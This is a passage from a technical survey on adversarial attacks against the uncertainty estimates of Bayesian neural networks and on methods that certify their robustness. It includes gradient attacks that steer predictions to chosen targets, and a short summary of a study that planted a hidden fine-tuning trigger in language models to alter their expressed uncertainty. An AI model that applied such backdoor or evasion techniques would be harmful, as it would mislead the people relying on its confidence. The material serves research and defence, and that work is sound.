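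The amount of training data could also explain HMC's advantage. The HMC network may have been trained on only 10,000 MNIST images, a sixth of the usual training set, and less data leaves a wider posterior. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) notes that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as the data grow, which makes it less useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

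The confidence figures fit this explanation. On clean MNIST images, the average negative log-likelihood was 0.20 for HMC and at most 0.02 for the other methods, which corresponds to typical probabilities for the correct class of about 0.82 and at least 0.98. Under PGD+, the averages were 4.5 for HMC and 10.0 to 10.8 for the others, so HMC was less confident both when it was right and when it was wrong. Masked gradients may also have weakened the attack on HMC's entropy. Training all four methods on the same 10,000 images would separate the effect of the inference method from that of the data.

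### Making unfamiliar inputs look familiar

BNNs more commonly use uncertainty to reject out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different source than the training data. For example, a network trained on digits should reject a picture of a shoe. The attacker's task is easier here because any class the network assigns to the shoe is wrong, so the attacker only has to lower the entropy of the prediction.

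Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images and used PGD to lower the entropy of the networks' predictions on the unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar images were clothing for the MNIST networks, digits for the FashionMNIST networks, and house numbers from the SVHN dataset for the CIFAR-10 networks. The table again gives the average selective accuracy.

| Inference method | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, PGD | FashionMNIST, no attack | FashionMNIST, PGD | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, PGD |
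|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 83.9% | 47.2% | 77.6% | 45.1% | – | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 83.9% | 20.0% | 77.1% | 21.4% | 77.5% | 15.3% |
| Mean-field variational | 83.9% | 18.0% | 75.3% | 16.8% | 79.2% | 15.3% |
| Function-space variational | 84.1% | 15.5% | 76.8% | 15.2% | 80.5% | 15.2% |

Without an attack, detection on MNIST is almost perfect. Under PGD, all three CIFAR-10 networks and both function-space networks score at or near the minimum, which means they reject nearly every genuine image before the first unfamiliar one. HMC again does best but is slightly worse than random rejection.

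Function-space inference lets the designer specify high uncertainty away from the training data, yet it has some of the lowest scores under attack. Its uncertainty is high on ordinary unfamiliar images, but an attacker can find nearby images where it is low. Ruling these out would require a certified lower bound on the uncertainty over the whole perturbation set.

### Steering predictions to a chosen target

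PGD+ lowers the entropy as far as it can. The attacks of Arce and colleagues instead steer a Bayesian model towards a prediction that the attacker has chosen, and they also work for regression. One family targets a single expected value. The attacker picks a function $g(x,y)$, such as the outcome itself or the profit it brings, and a target $G^*$, then solves

$$\min_{x'\in T}\;\big\|\mu(x')-G^*\big\|^2,\qquad \mu(x')=\mathbb{E}_{y\mid x',\mathcal{D}}\big[g(x',y)\big]$$

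The gradient is $2(\mu-G^*)^\top\nabla\mu$, a product of two quantities that the attacker can only estimate from samples. If both estimates came from the same samples, their errors would be correlated and the product would be biased. The attacker therefore draws a separate batch for each estimate.

The input affects $g$ directly and also changes the distribution of $y$, so the second factor has two terms:

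$$\nabla\mu(x')=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_{x'}g(x',y)+g(x',y)\,\nabla_{x'}\log p(y\mid x',w)\big]$$

The other family targets the whole posterior predictive distribution. The attacker writes down a desired distribution $\pi_A(y)$ and minimises its KL divergence from the BNN's prediction, $\mathrm{KL}[\pi_A(y)\,\|\,p(y\mid x',\mathcal{D})]$. The gradient is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_A}\left[\frac{\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[\nabla_{x'}p(y\mid x',w)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[p(y\mid x',w)\big]}\right]$$

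where both inner averages run over the posterior. Sample means give a biased estimate of this ratio because the average of a reciprocal is not the reciprocal of the average. Suppose half the posterior samples give an outcome a probability of 0.2 and half give it 0.6. The mean is 0.4, so the correct reciprocal is 2.5. An estimate from a single sample is either 5 or 1.67, with an average of 3.33. With two samples the average is 2.92. More samples reduce the bias, but no finite number removes it.

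Multilevel Monte Carlo removes it by adding up corrections. Let $g_M$ be the plain estimate of the ratio from $M$ posterior samples, and let $M_\ell=M_0\,2^\ell$, so that each level doubles the number of samples. The unbiased value is an infinite sum:

$$\mathbb{E}[g_{M_0}]+\sum_{\ell=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}\big[g_{M_\ell}-g_{M_{\ell-1}}\big]$$

In the example, with $M_0=1$, the first term is 3.33, the first correction is $-0.42$, and the later corrections add up to another $-0.42$, which gives 2.5. The algorithm cannot compute infinitely many corrections, so it picks one level $\ell$ at random, with probability $\omega_\ell$, computes only that term, and divides it by $\omega_\ell$. The division gives rare levels more weight when they are picked, so the estimate equals the full sum on average.

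The algorithm reduces the noise by using the same $M_\ell$ samples for both parts of a correction. It computes the ratio from all the samples and from each half, then subtracts the average of the two half-sample ratios from the full-sample ratio.

The level probabilities fall as $2^{-\tau\ell}$, where $\tau$ is now a decay rate. The expected number of samples per draw is finite if $\tau>1$, and is about $2.2M_0$ when $\tau=1.5$. A larger $\tau$ saves computation but makes the estimate noisier. Arce and colleagues confirmed in a linear model with a known gradient that the estimates centre on the right value. In their attack experiments, they compared the method with a one-step attack but not with the plain biased estimate, so it is unclear how much the correction improves an attack in practice.

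### Results in regression

Arce and colleagues first attacked Bayesian linear regression, whose predictive distribution has an exact formula, although it is not a neural network. In the attack on the mean, the target was twice the average outcome in the training data. In the attack on the full distribution, the target was a distribution with twice the mean and four times the variance of the original prediction. The table shows how far the predictions remained from these targets for perturbations of Euclidean length up to $\epsilon$.

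| Dataset | Error in the mean, no attack | $\epsilon=0.2$ | $\epsilon=0.5$ | KL divergence, no attack | $\epsilon=0.2$ | $\epsilon=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 5.94 | 4.07 | 1.39 | 20.0 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| Heating load of buildings | 5.96 | 4.94 | 3.52 | 31.5 | 24.4 | 15.8 |
| California house prices | 2.27 | 0.36 | 0.025 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The house-price model was the easiest to steer, and its mean almost reached the target at $\epsilon=0.5$. Full distributions were harder to match because the attacker has to control the mean and the variance with one perturbation. The attacks on the mean also made the predictions much less accurate. On the wine data, the error against the true scores rose from 0.90 to 4.75 at $\epsilon=0.5$.

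In the winery attack on a BNN, the target of 3 was an expected market value rather than a quality score, and small gains in quality bring large gains in price. In a second attack on the same network, which used a relative of HMC for inference, the winery wanted the rating agency to expect a better wine but be less certain about it, so the target had double the mean and four times the variance. At $\epsilon=0.7$, the predicted probability that the quality exceeds 7.5 rose from nearly zero to over 0.9. Quality scores in this dataset only run from 3 to 8, so a plausibility check might catch this attack.

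The way the perturbation's size is calculated affects which measurements the attack changes. When the sum of the absolute changes was limited to 0.3, the attack altered only six of the 11 measurements, and one of them accounted for more than half of the total change. Arce and colleagues suggest that defenders could protect such influential measurements first.

### Why raising entropy is easier than lowering it

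For classification, Arce and colleagues trained a variational BNN with two hidden layers of ten neurons on MNIST and used notMNIST, images of the letters A to J, as the unfamiliar data. Before the attack, predictive entropy was low for digits and high for letters. The attacker tried to raise it for digits with a target that gives every class a probability of 1/10, and to lower it for letters with a target that puts all the probability on one class.

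At $\epsilon=0.5$, the attack on the digits made the BNN nearly useless for telling digits from letters. Lowering the entropy of the letters took larger perturbations, but at $\epsilon=0.5$ it also made the two groups almost indistinguishable. When the system kept only the images with the lowest entropy, the attack sharply reduced accuracy at every threshold. Both families of attack did about equally well on letters, but targeting the whole distribution worked better on digits.

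Arce and colleagues report this difference without explaining it in detail, but the definition of entropy accounts for much of it. The averaged prediction has low entropy only if nearly all posterior samples give the same class a high probability. Take ten samples that each give class A a probability of 0.99, with B the only alternative. The predictive entropy is 0.08 bits. If one sample switches to 0.01, the average falls to 0.892 and the entropy rises to 0.49 bits, about six times as much. To reverse this, the attacker would have to switch that sample back to A while keeping the other nine there. With an unfamiliar image, many samples typically disagree from the start, so the attacker would have to switch many of them.

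Raising entropy is also geometrically easier than lowering it. The success of small adversarial perturbations shows that a clean image usually lies close to a decision boundary, where entropy is high. Moving away from the training data in almost any direction also tends to increase disagreement among the posterior samples. To lower the entropy, an attacker must find one of the fewer directions that lead to a region where all the samples agree.

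The size of the perturbation also matters. In the MNIST tests of Feng and colleagues, the attacker had no difficulty lowering entropy, but each of the 784 pixels could change by up to 0.3. The perturbation could therefore have a Euclidean length of up to 8.4, about 17 times the 0.5 in the notMNIST test.

Raising uncertainty can be difficult too. In linear regression, the predictive variance is the noise in the data plus a term for the uncertain weights, and only the second term depends on the input. Arce and colleagues simulated 1,000 observations with two independent features and a noise variance of 1, and used 700 of them for training. At distance $d$ from the centre of the data, the variance is about $1+d^2/700$. To quadruple it, an attacker has to move the input to $d\approx46$, whereas most of the data lie within a distance of 3. With ten training points, $d\approx6$ would be enough.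 Strongly correlated features (a correlation of about 0.98) made the attack possible even with the larger dataset, because the data then constrain the weights only weakly in one direction.

### Attackers with partial knowledge

The attacks described so far assume full access to the model. Arce and colleagues also tried four gray-box attackers on the wine BNN, each of which computed the perturbation on its own model. The table gives the distance between the resulting market value and the target of 3 at $\epsilon=0.5$. Without an attack, the distance is about 1.6.

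| What the attacker has | Distance from target |
|---|---|
| All the data, but a different architecture | almost as small as with full access |
| The 7 most predictive features of 11 | 0.43 |
| A third of the training data | 0.73 |
| The 7 least predictive features | 1.36 |

Keeping the most predictive features secret removes most of the danger, but secrecy about the architecture hardly helps. The same holds for attacks on the full distribution, where only the attacker with the least predictive features did much worse.

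Secrecy was more effective in the simulated linear model, where the attacker had a different sample of data and a different prior than the defender's. Small attacks on the mean still worked, but no attack raised the variance at any $\epsilon$. This may be because any two models that fit the same relationship predict similar means, whereas the variance from uncertain weights depends on which data the defender used. However, an experiment with one small linear model is weak evidence about BNNs.

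### Larger models and Bayesian adapters

Defences that protect the predicted label may not protect the uncertainty estimate. Arce and colleagues compared defences against an attack on entropy and found that, at every perturbation size, a model trained on adversarial examples was less accurate than the undefended model and gave the correct answer a lower probability.

The same problem affects larger, non-Bayesian models. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) examines CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them with text descriptions. Three strong attacks with an $\epsilon$ of only 1/255 lowered both its accuracy and its predictive entropy on most of 16 datasets. CLIP therefore appeared more certain on the attacked images, although none of the attacks was designed to change its uncertainty.

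*Uncertainty is Fragile* (2024) describes an attack on language models through their training data. Fine-tuning on 2,000 multiple-choice questions planted a hidden trigger that changes how uncertain the model is about its answers. The trigger worked in 97% to 100% of cases on four models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, and accuracy without the trigger stayed the same. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) studies attacks on the confidence that language models state in words.

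Researchers have applied Bayesian methods to language models mainly through adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train while the original model stays fixed. A Bayesian adapter has a distribution over these weights. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) compares several variants, typically averaging ten samples per answer. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) reports accuracy up to four percentage points higher than a standard adapter's. On one reasoning benchmark, it also reports an 84% lower calibration error, which is the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

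There seems to be no published attack yet on the uncertainty estimates of Bayesian adapters. Their good calibration on clean inputs is little evidence that they would resist one, because the BNNs that PGD+ defeated also had excellent selective accuracy on clean images. All samples from a Bayesian adapter share the billions of fixed weights in the original model, so they may share its weaknesses. However, an attacker cannot change text by tiny amounts, as with pixels, and would need a version of PGD+ that searches over words.

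## Proving how much of the posterior is safe

A certificate can rule out adversarial examples, whereas attacks may fail even when such examples exist. A BNN's posterior may contain both safe and unsafe networks, so one must first decide what to certify.

*Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cardelli, Kwiatkowska et al., 2019) uses sampling to estimate what share of the posterior is vulnerable. *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti et al., 2020) gives a method for proving a lower bound on the share that is safe.

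### Safety as a region of weight space

Let $T$ be the perturbation set and $S$ the set of safe outputs. In classification, $S$ contains the outputs in which the correct class has the highest score. With ten classes, this amounts to nine linear inequalities. Probabilistic robustness is the posterior probability that a sampled network $f^w$ is safe on the whole of $T$:

$$P_{\text{safe}}(T,S)=\mathrm{Prob}_{w\sim p(w\mid\mathcal{D})}\big(f^w(x)\in S\ \text{ for all } x\in T\big)$$

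Whether a network is safe depends only on its weights. Let $H$ be the set of all weight vectors whose networks are safe on $T$. A sampled network is safe exactly when its weights lie in $H$, so

$$P_{\text{safe}}(T,S)=\int_H p(w\mid\mathcal{D})\,dw$$

Nobody can compute $H$ exactly for a network of useful size, because even deciding whether one weight vector belongs to it is NP-complete. But the posterior probability of any subset of $H$ is a lower bound on the posterior probability of $H$.

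A lower bound of 0.7 means that at least 70% of the posterior consists of networks that no input in $T$ can fool. The other 30% may be unsafe, or the method may have failed to prove it safe.

The bound does not guarantee that the BNN's decision is safe. Suppose that in a two-class problem, 70% of the networks always give the correct class a probability of 0.51, and the attacker can push the other 30% down to 0.01. The averaged probability is then 0.36, so the decision is wrong. The decision can also be safe when $P_{\text{safe}}$ is zero. This can happen if ten equally probable networks each have one adversarial example, all different, because at least nine of them are right on any given input. Decision robustness, which concerns the averaged prediction, therefore needs its own certificate.

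A bound also holds only for the posterior the method analysed, which is usually a Gaussian approximation. If the approximation and the exact posterior can differ by up to $d$ in the probability they give to a region, a lower bound of $0.7$ for the approximation becomes only $0.7-d$ for the exact posterior, and nobody can compute $d$ for a real network.

### Collecting safe boxes

Wicker and colleagues' algorithm builds up part of $H$ from boxes. Within a box, each weight can vary independently between a lower and an upper limit.

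1. Draw a weight vector from the posterior.
2. Put a box around it that extends a fixed multiple of each weight's spread in both directions.
3. Propagate the perturbation set and the weight box through the network together. This gives an interval for each output that contains every value the network can produce.
4. Keep the box if all the outputs in these intervals are safe. Otherwise discard it.
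5. Repeat this many times, then add up the posterior probability of the boxes, without counting any overlap twice.

With independent Gaussian weights, the probability of a box with limits $l_j$ and $u_j$ is a product over the weights:

$$P(\text{box})=\prod_j\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{u_j-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{l_j-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}\right)\right]$$

Here $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The overlap of two boxes is also a box, so the same formula gives its probability. In 2023, Wicker and colleagues proposed handling overlaps with Bonferroni inequalities. The simplest version adds the probabilities of all the boxes and subtracts the probability of every pairwise overlap, which never overstates the probability of their union.

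If the weights are correlated, the product formula no longer applies. One can still estimate the probability of each box by sampling, but the result has statistical error.

### Interval propagation with uncertain weights

Certifiers for ordinary networks propagate intervals for the inputs through fixed weights. In a weight box, the weights are intervals too. A neuron computes $\zeta=\sum_j W_j z_j+b$, where the $z_j$ are the outputs of the previous layer. The product $W_j z_j$ is linear in each factor when the other is fixed, so its extremes lie at the corners of the two intervals:

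$$t_j^L=\min\{W_j^Lz_j^L,\;W_j^Lz_j^U,\;W_j^Uz_j^L,\;W_j^Uz_j^U\}$$

The upper value $t_j^U$ is the maximum of the same four products. Adding up the terms gives

$$\zeta\in\Big[\sum_j t_j^L+b^L,\;\sum_j t_j^U+b^U\Big]$$

An activation function that never decreases, such as ReLU, maps the ends of this interval to the ends of the next one. The procedure then moves on to the next layer.

Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, illustrate the search for safe weights with a network that has only two:

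$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(w_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x)\big)$$

Both weights follow $N(0,1)$, and an output is safe if $y\le1$. The attacker can choose any $x$ between 0.9 and 1.1, and the box has $w_1$ in $[0.4,0.8]$ and $w_2$ in $[-0.5,1]$. The corner products for $w_1x$ are 0.36, 0.44, 0.72 and 0.88, so the hidden neuron's value lies in $[0.36,0.88]$. The corner products in the second layer are $-0.18$, $-0.44$, 0.36 and 0.88. After the final ReLU, $y$ lies in $[0,0.88]$, so the box is safe.

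Two larger boxes are also safe, because in each of them the output is always zero:

| $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Output | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.8 | −0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.88 | 7.1% |
| −4 to 0 | −4 to 4 | 0 | 50.0% |
| 0 to 4 | −4 to 0 | 0 | 25.0% |

The small box overlaps the last one where $w_2$ is negative, and the overlap has a probability of 2.5%. The three boxes together therefore prove that $P_{\text{safe}}$ is at least 79.5%. Numerical integration gives a true value of about 94%. Most of the missing probability lies next to the curve $w_1w_2=0.91$, which rectangular boxes can only approximate in steps.

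Subtracting the total probability of the unsafe boxes from 1 gives an upper bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$. A single input on which all of a box's networks fail is enough to prove that the box is unsafe. Wicker and colleagues (2023) search for such an input by attacking the sampled network with FGSM or PGD, then propagate it through the weight box. In the example, if $x=1.1$ and both weights lie between 1 and 4, the output is at least 1.1, so the whole box is unsafe. The box has a probability of 2.5%, so $P_{\text{safe}}$ is at most 97.5%.

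### Tightening the bounds with linear functions

Interval propagation is exact in this example because each variable appears only once. In larger networks, the same input reaches the output along many paths, and interval propagation does not require it to have the same value on all of them.

If $w_a$, $w_b$ and $x$ all lie between 0.9 and 1.1, each product in $w_ax-w_bx$ lies in $[0.81,1.21]$, so interval propagation gives $[-0.4,0.4]$ for the difference. But the difference equals $x(w_a-w_b)$, which can only reach $\pm0.22$.

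Linear bound propagation keeps track of such dependencies by bounding each neuron with linear functions of the inputs and weights. To bound a product, Wicker and colleagues use McCormick's inequalities. Since $W-W^L$ and $z-z^L$ are never negative, neither is their product, and expanding it gives

$$Wz\;\ge\;W^Lz+Wz^L-W^Lz^L$$

Similarly, $(W^U-W)(z-z^L)\ge0$ gives an upper bound:

$$Wz\;\le\;W^Uz+Wz^L-W^Uz^L$$

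In the example, subtracting the upper bound for $w_bx$ from the lower bound for $w_ax$ gives $-0.2x+0.9(w_a-w_b)+0.18$. Its minimum is $-0.22$, which is exactly the true minimum. Activation functions also need a line above and a line below, and these lines make the bounds somewhat looser at each layer.

The tighter linear bounds take more computation than interval propagation. Their computation time grows with the square of the number of layers, while that of interval propagation grows linearly. On a small aircraft collision-avoidance network, Wicker and colleagues needed 723 seconds with linear bounds and 136 seconds with intervals for the same property and number of samples.

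Both methods give better results if they bound the difference between two class scores instead of bounding each score separately, because the safety condition depends only on such differences.

### What happens with many weights

A few boxes can easily cover the posterior over two weights, but real networks have thousands or millions of weights. When the posterior is an independent Gaussian, the probability of a box is a product with one factor per weight, so it shrinks exponentially as weights are added. The table shows this probability for one box centred on the mean.

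| Reach in each direction | 1 weight | 1,000 weights | 100,000 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 95.4% | $6\times10^{-21}$ | about $10^{-2022}$ |
| 3 standard deviations | 99.7% | 6.7% | $4\times10^{-118}$ |
| 4 standard deviations | 99.994% | 94% | 0.2% |
| 5 standard deviations | 99.99994% | 99.9% | 94% |

The required box width grows slowly with the number of weights, but the threshold is sharp. Narrower boxes give a worthless certificate, and adding more of them doesn't help because it would take exponentially many. Wide boxes are harder to certify because all the weights may take their worst values at once, which makes the output intervals wide too.

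Centring the boxes on random draws from the posterior further reduces how much of it they cover. With 1,000 weights, a box that reaches four standard deviations from a random draw holds 0.9% of the posterior on average, compared with 94% for the same box around the mean.

In 2020, Wicker and colleagues reported a probabilistic robustness above 0.9 for more than half of 100 MNIST images, on a BNN with two hidden layers of 256 neurons. Batten and colleagues later found an error in the published code that led to large overestimates. For each weight, the code merged the intervals from all the safe boxes before multiplying the results across weights.

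For example, if two safe boxes have intervals that never overlap and each box covers 40% of every weight's distribution, the correct total for ten weights is $2\times0.4^{10}$, or 0.02%. The method is correct, but the code would compute $0.8^{10}$, or 10.7%. That figure includes all 1,024 boxes that can be formed by taking each weight's interval from either box, although only the original two have passed the safety check. Batten and colleagues asked two machine-learning experts to review the code without telling them that it might contain an error, and both found the error.

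Some results in Wicker and colleagues' 2023 paper are also hard to reconcile with the formula. One BNN predicts the strength of concrete from eight measurements. It has 100 hidden neurons, which gives it 1,001 weights and biases, and its posterior is an independent Gaussian. The paper reports that typical inputs met the required probabilistic robustness of above 0.7 for perturbations up to about 0.03. But Wicker and colleagues used only ten boxes, each extending two standard deviations either side of its center in every weight and bias, and together these hold at most $6\times10^{-20}$ of the posterior.

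The same discrepancy affects their largest experiment, on aircraft collision avoidance. They reported a lower bound above 0.98 for 74% of 1.8 million flight situations, using five boxes that reach 2.5 standard deviations. For a network with four inputs, 125 hidden neurons and five outputs, these boxes contain less than a millionth of the posterior. Either the settings or the calculation must differ from the published description, so these figures need checking before anyone relies on them. In the 2025 version of the paper, Wicker and colleagues report certificates for larger networks, with more than 16,000 inputs.

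### Growing the boxes

The 2020 algorithm uses one box size for all images. Boxes that are too small hold almost no probability, and boxes that are too large fail the safety check. The best size differs from image to image.

Batten and colleagues therefore start with a small box around each draw and enlarge it step by step. After $j$ steps, the box extends $j\lambda$ standard deviations in each direction, where $\lambda$ is the step size. They stop when linear bound propagation can no longer prove the box safe, and keep the last box that passed. They call this pure iterative expansion.

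Their second method, gradient-guided iterative expansion, grows the box by different amounts in different directions. It computes how the safety margin, such as the correct class's lead over another class, changes with each weight. If increasing a weight raises the margin, the box grows further upwards in that weight, and if increasing it lowers the margin, the box grows further downwards. If the gradient is zero, the box grows further in both directions.

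Zero gradients are common in ReLU networks because many neurons are inactive for a given input. In the two-weight example, the hidden neuron is inactive whenever $w_1$ is negative. Neither weight then affects the output locally, so the method expands the box quickly in all directions, towards the large box that holds half of the posterior. The gradient is only a guide because neurons switch on and off as the weights change, so every box must still pass the safety check.

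Given the same draws and initial box size, uniform expansion gives a bound at least as high as fixed boxes do, because its first box is the fixed box. Batten and colleagues state the same for the gradient-guided version, but their argument does not fully apply there, because that version's first box is already larger than the fixed one and may fail a check that the fixed box would pass.

They compared the three methods using the corrected code. They allowed each method the same number of linear bound propagation runs per image and tuned the fixed box size by grid search. The table gives the average lower bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$. The MNIST networks have one or two hidden layers of the stated width.

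| Network | Accuracy | $\epsilon$ | Fixed boxes | Uniform expansion | Gradient-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1×128 | 96% | 0.025 | 26.0% | 56.9% | 58.4% |
| MNIST, 1×256 | 94% | 0.025 | 22.0% | 50.0% | 51.2% |
| MNIST, 1×512 | 94% | 0.025 | 10.0% | 35.0% | 37.3% |
| MNIST, 2×256 | 92% | 0.001 | 72.0% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| MNIST, 2×512 | 82% | 0.001 | 22.0% | 22.0% | 26.1% |
| MNIST, 2×1024 | 68% | 0.001 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
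| MNIST, 2×50 | 96% | 0.01 | 58.6% | 67.3% | 71.8% |
| MNIST, 2×150 | 92% | 0.001 | 49.8% | 54.9% | 56.4% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 72% | 0 | 22.0% | 27.1% | 35.6% |

The abstract describes the new bounds as up to 40% tighter. In the table, the largest gain is 32 percentage points, and the bounds more than double for all three networks with one hidden layer. Most of the gain on MNIST comes from the step-by-step expansion, while the gradient matters more on CIFAR-10. Using the gradient raised the bound for one CIFAR-10 image from 36.5% to 97.8%. Computing the gradients added at most 3.3% to the running time.

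The perturbations are tiny, though. The usual $\epsilon$ for MNIST is 0.3, and 0.001 is a quarter of the difference between neighbouring grey levels in an ordinary image file. For CIFAR-10, $\epsilon$ is zero, so those figures are lower bounds on the share of the posterior that classifies the unaltered image correctly, and they don't measure adversarial robustness. That network is only partly Bayesian, because its five convolutional layers have fixed weights.

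The six MNIST networks from the 2020 experiments also have very narrow posteriors, with standard deviations of about $10^{-5}$, so nearly all samples from each posterior are almost the same network. On the 1×256 network, 89% of correctly classified images had a bound above 99.9% or below 0.1%, as one would expect if the samples tend to be all safe or all unsafe on a given image. The 2×50 and 2×150 networks have broader posteriors, with standard deviations of about $10^{-3}$.

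For most networks, a gap remains between the bounds and the share of safe networks found by sampling. Batten and colleagues say that scaling up is difficult because larger networks have more weights and bound propagation becomes looser in them. Tighter bounds would help with both by allowing larger boxes.

### Statistical guarantees from sampled networks

Cardelli and colleagues avoid weight boxes altogether. They draw $n$ networks from the posterior and run an existing verifier for ordinary networks on each. The share of networks that pass is an estimate of $P_{\text{safe}}$. By a Chernoff bound, this estimate is within $\theta$ of the true value, except with probability at most $\delta$, if

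$$n>\frac{1}{2\theta^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

For an error of at most 0.05 with 99% confidence, this gives $200\times\ln200\approx1{,}060$ networks. If 90% of them pass, the true share lies between 85% and 95% with 99% confidence. Reducing the error to 0.01 at the same confidence takes about 26,500 networks.

The number of samples does not depend on the number of weights, so the guarantee avoids the exponential shrinkage of boxes. However, each sample requires a complete verification, which can be slow for a large network.

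To run fewer verifications, Cardelli and colleagues check after each sample whether they can stop. Massart's bound requires fewer samples when the true share of safe networks is close to 0 or 1, but it depends on that unknown share. They therefore use a confidence interval for the share, computed from the samples so far, and reserve part of $\delta$ for the possibility that this interval is wrong. If they reserve 0.001 of a total $\delta$ of 0.01 and every network passes, about 220 networks are enough instead of 1,060.

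The safety property has two versions. In the first, a network is unsafe if its class probabilities can change by more than a set amount anywhere in $T$. In the second, a class is drawn at random from the predicted probabilities, and the network is unsafe if that class can change. The second version also reflects noise in the data, so an input whose classes are all about equally likely will usually count as unsafe.

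Wicker and colleagues argue that statistical guarantees may not suffice for safety-critical uses because they can fail. But with an error of 0.05, lowering the probability of failure $\delta$ from 1% to one in a million only requires sampling about 2,900 networks instead of 1,060. For a wide posterior over many weights, the statistical estimate is likely to be far more informative than a bound that is certain to hold but close to zero.

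The formula assumes independent draws. Variational inference and dropout provide these, but successive HMC samples are correlated, so the guarantee does not apply directly to HMC samples.

The approach is simpler for HMC, because an HMC network usually averages over a fixed set of stored samples, which one can treat as the whole posterior. Each box then shrinks to a single point, and with 100 samples each point has a probability of 1%. If a verifier proves 70 of them safe, $P_{\text{safe}}$ is at least 0.7 for the stored set. This bound has no statistical error, and the number of weights causes no difficulty. In the collision-avoidance tests of Wicker and colleagues, computing bounds took 0.07 seconds with HMC and 0.54 seconds with a Gaussian posterior. But the bound applies only to the stored samples, not to the exact posterior they approximate.

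### Averaging over the worst outcomes

Probabilistic robustness counts every failing network equally, whether it narrowly favors the wrong class or gives it nearly all the probability. In *Risk-Averse Certification of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) measure how bad the failures are by subtracting, for each output, the probability of the correct class from the highest probability of any other class. The result ranges from $-1$, for a confident correct answer, to 1, for a confident error.

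They then compute the conditional value at risk, a measure from finance. At risk level $\alpha$, it is the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes, so it covers the worst quarter at $\alpha=0.25$ and all outcomes at $\alpha=1$.

Their tool, RAC-BNN, draws random weights, along with random inputs from the allowed perturbations, and computes the average from the resulting outputs. The error bound is proportional to $1/\alpha$, so halving $\alpha$ requires about four times as many samples for the same margin. On MNIST, a margin of 0.1 with 95% confidence requires 2,520 samples for $\alpha=1$ and 38,844 for $\alpha=0.25$. The table gives results for three kinds of perturbation, each with a margin of 0.1.

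| Dataset | Perturbation | All outcomes | Worst half | Worst quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Pixel noise | −0.999 | −0.999 | −0.999 |
| MNIST | Rotation | −0.998 | −0.998 | −0.997 |
| MNIST | Contrast | −0.997 | −0.993 | −0.986 |
| FashionMNIST | Pixel noise | −0.191 | 0.443 | 0.885 |
| FashionMNIST | Rotation | −0.119 | 0.525 | 0.964 |
| FashionMNIST | Contrast | −0.152 | 0.562 | 0.849 |

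On FashionMNIST, the overall average is on the safe side, but it hides that the worst quarter is mostly confident errors.

However, these guarantees do not cover an attacker who chooses the worst input. Suppose one in 10,000 perturbed images fools every network in the posterior completely, and all the others get confident correct answers. The average over the worst quarter would still be $-0.9992$, about the same as for MNIST with pixel noise. Cardelli and colleagues had already objected in 2019 to methods that assume a distribution over inputs, because adversarial examples often occupy a negligible part of the input space.

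Zhang and colleagues' comparison of RAC-BNN with BNN-DP, which certifies the expected output, is uneven because BNN-DP's bounds hold for every allowed input, while RAC-BNN's concern averages over random inputs. On MNIST, RAC-BNN gave an interval of width 0.2 in about one second, while BNN-DP took 25 seconds and gave a width of 1.57.

### Related certifiers from 2025 and 2026

Several recent methods compute probabilities of safety for ordinary networks with fixed weights. *BaB-prob* (2025) tests whether a network keeps its decision with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%, under Gaussian noise on the input. It uses branch and bound, which splits a problem into smaller cases until bounds can decide each one. On small test networks it matched the known answers, while two older verifiers left some problems undecided.

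*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) divides the input space into safe, unsafe and undecided boxes. As in the methods for BNNs, the safe boxes give a lower bound on the probability of safety and the unsafe boxes an upper bound. The method uses regression trees to split the space near the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, rather than placing boxes at random. A BNN certifier could in principle split its weight space in the same way, but that space has far more dimensions. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, while even the smallest one-layer network tested by Batten and colleagues has over 100,000 weights, so splitting each weight's range just once would create more boxes than any computer could check.

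A third method may be easier to adapt because it tightens the bounds themselves. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) estimates the range of each hidden neuron by sampling and uses these narrower ranges to compute linear bounds. The resulting bounds are much tighter but hold only at a stated confidence level. For a BNN, one could sample weights from the box along with the inputs, which might allow larger boxes to pass the safety check. The certificate would then be statistical, like that of Cardelli and colleagues, so the method would have to improve on verifying sampled networks one by one.

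## Proving that the averaged decision cannot change

A BNN acts on its averaged prediction, so anyone who wants to know whether an attacker can change its answer needs a certificate for that average. Decision robustness is the property that the decision stays safe on the whole perturbation set $T$. In classification, the correct class $c$ must keep the highest averaged probability:

$$\bar p_c(x')>\bar p_j(x')\quad\text{for all } x'\in T \text{ and all } j\neq c$$

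In regression, the average output must stay within a tolerated range.

The averaged decision can change even when most posterior samples are safe, and it can stay the same when none of them is. Suppose there are two classes and three equally probable samples. Each sample gives the correct class a probability of 0.3 at one input and 0.9 everywhere else, and that input is different for each sample. None of the samples is safe, but the average probability of the correct class never falls below 0.7, so the averaged decision doesn't change.

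### Bounding the average with weight boxes

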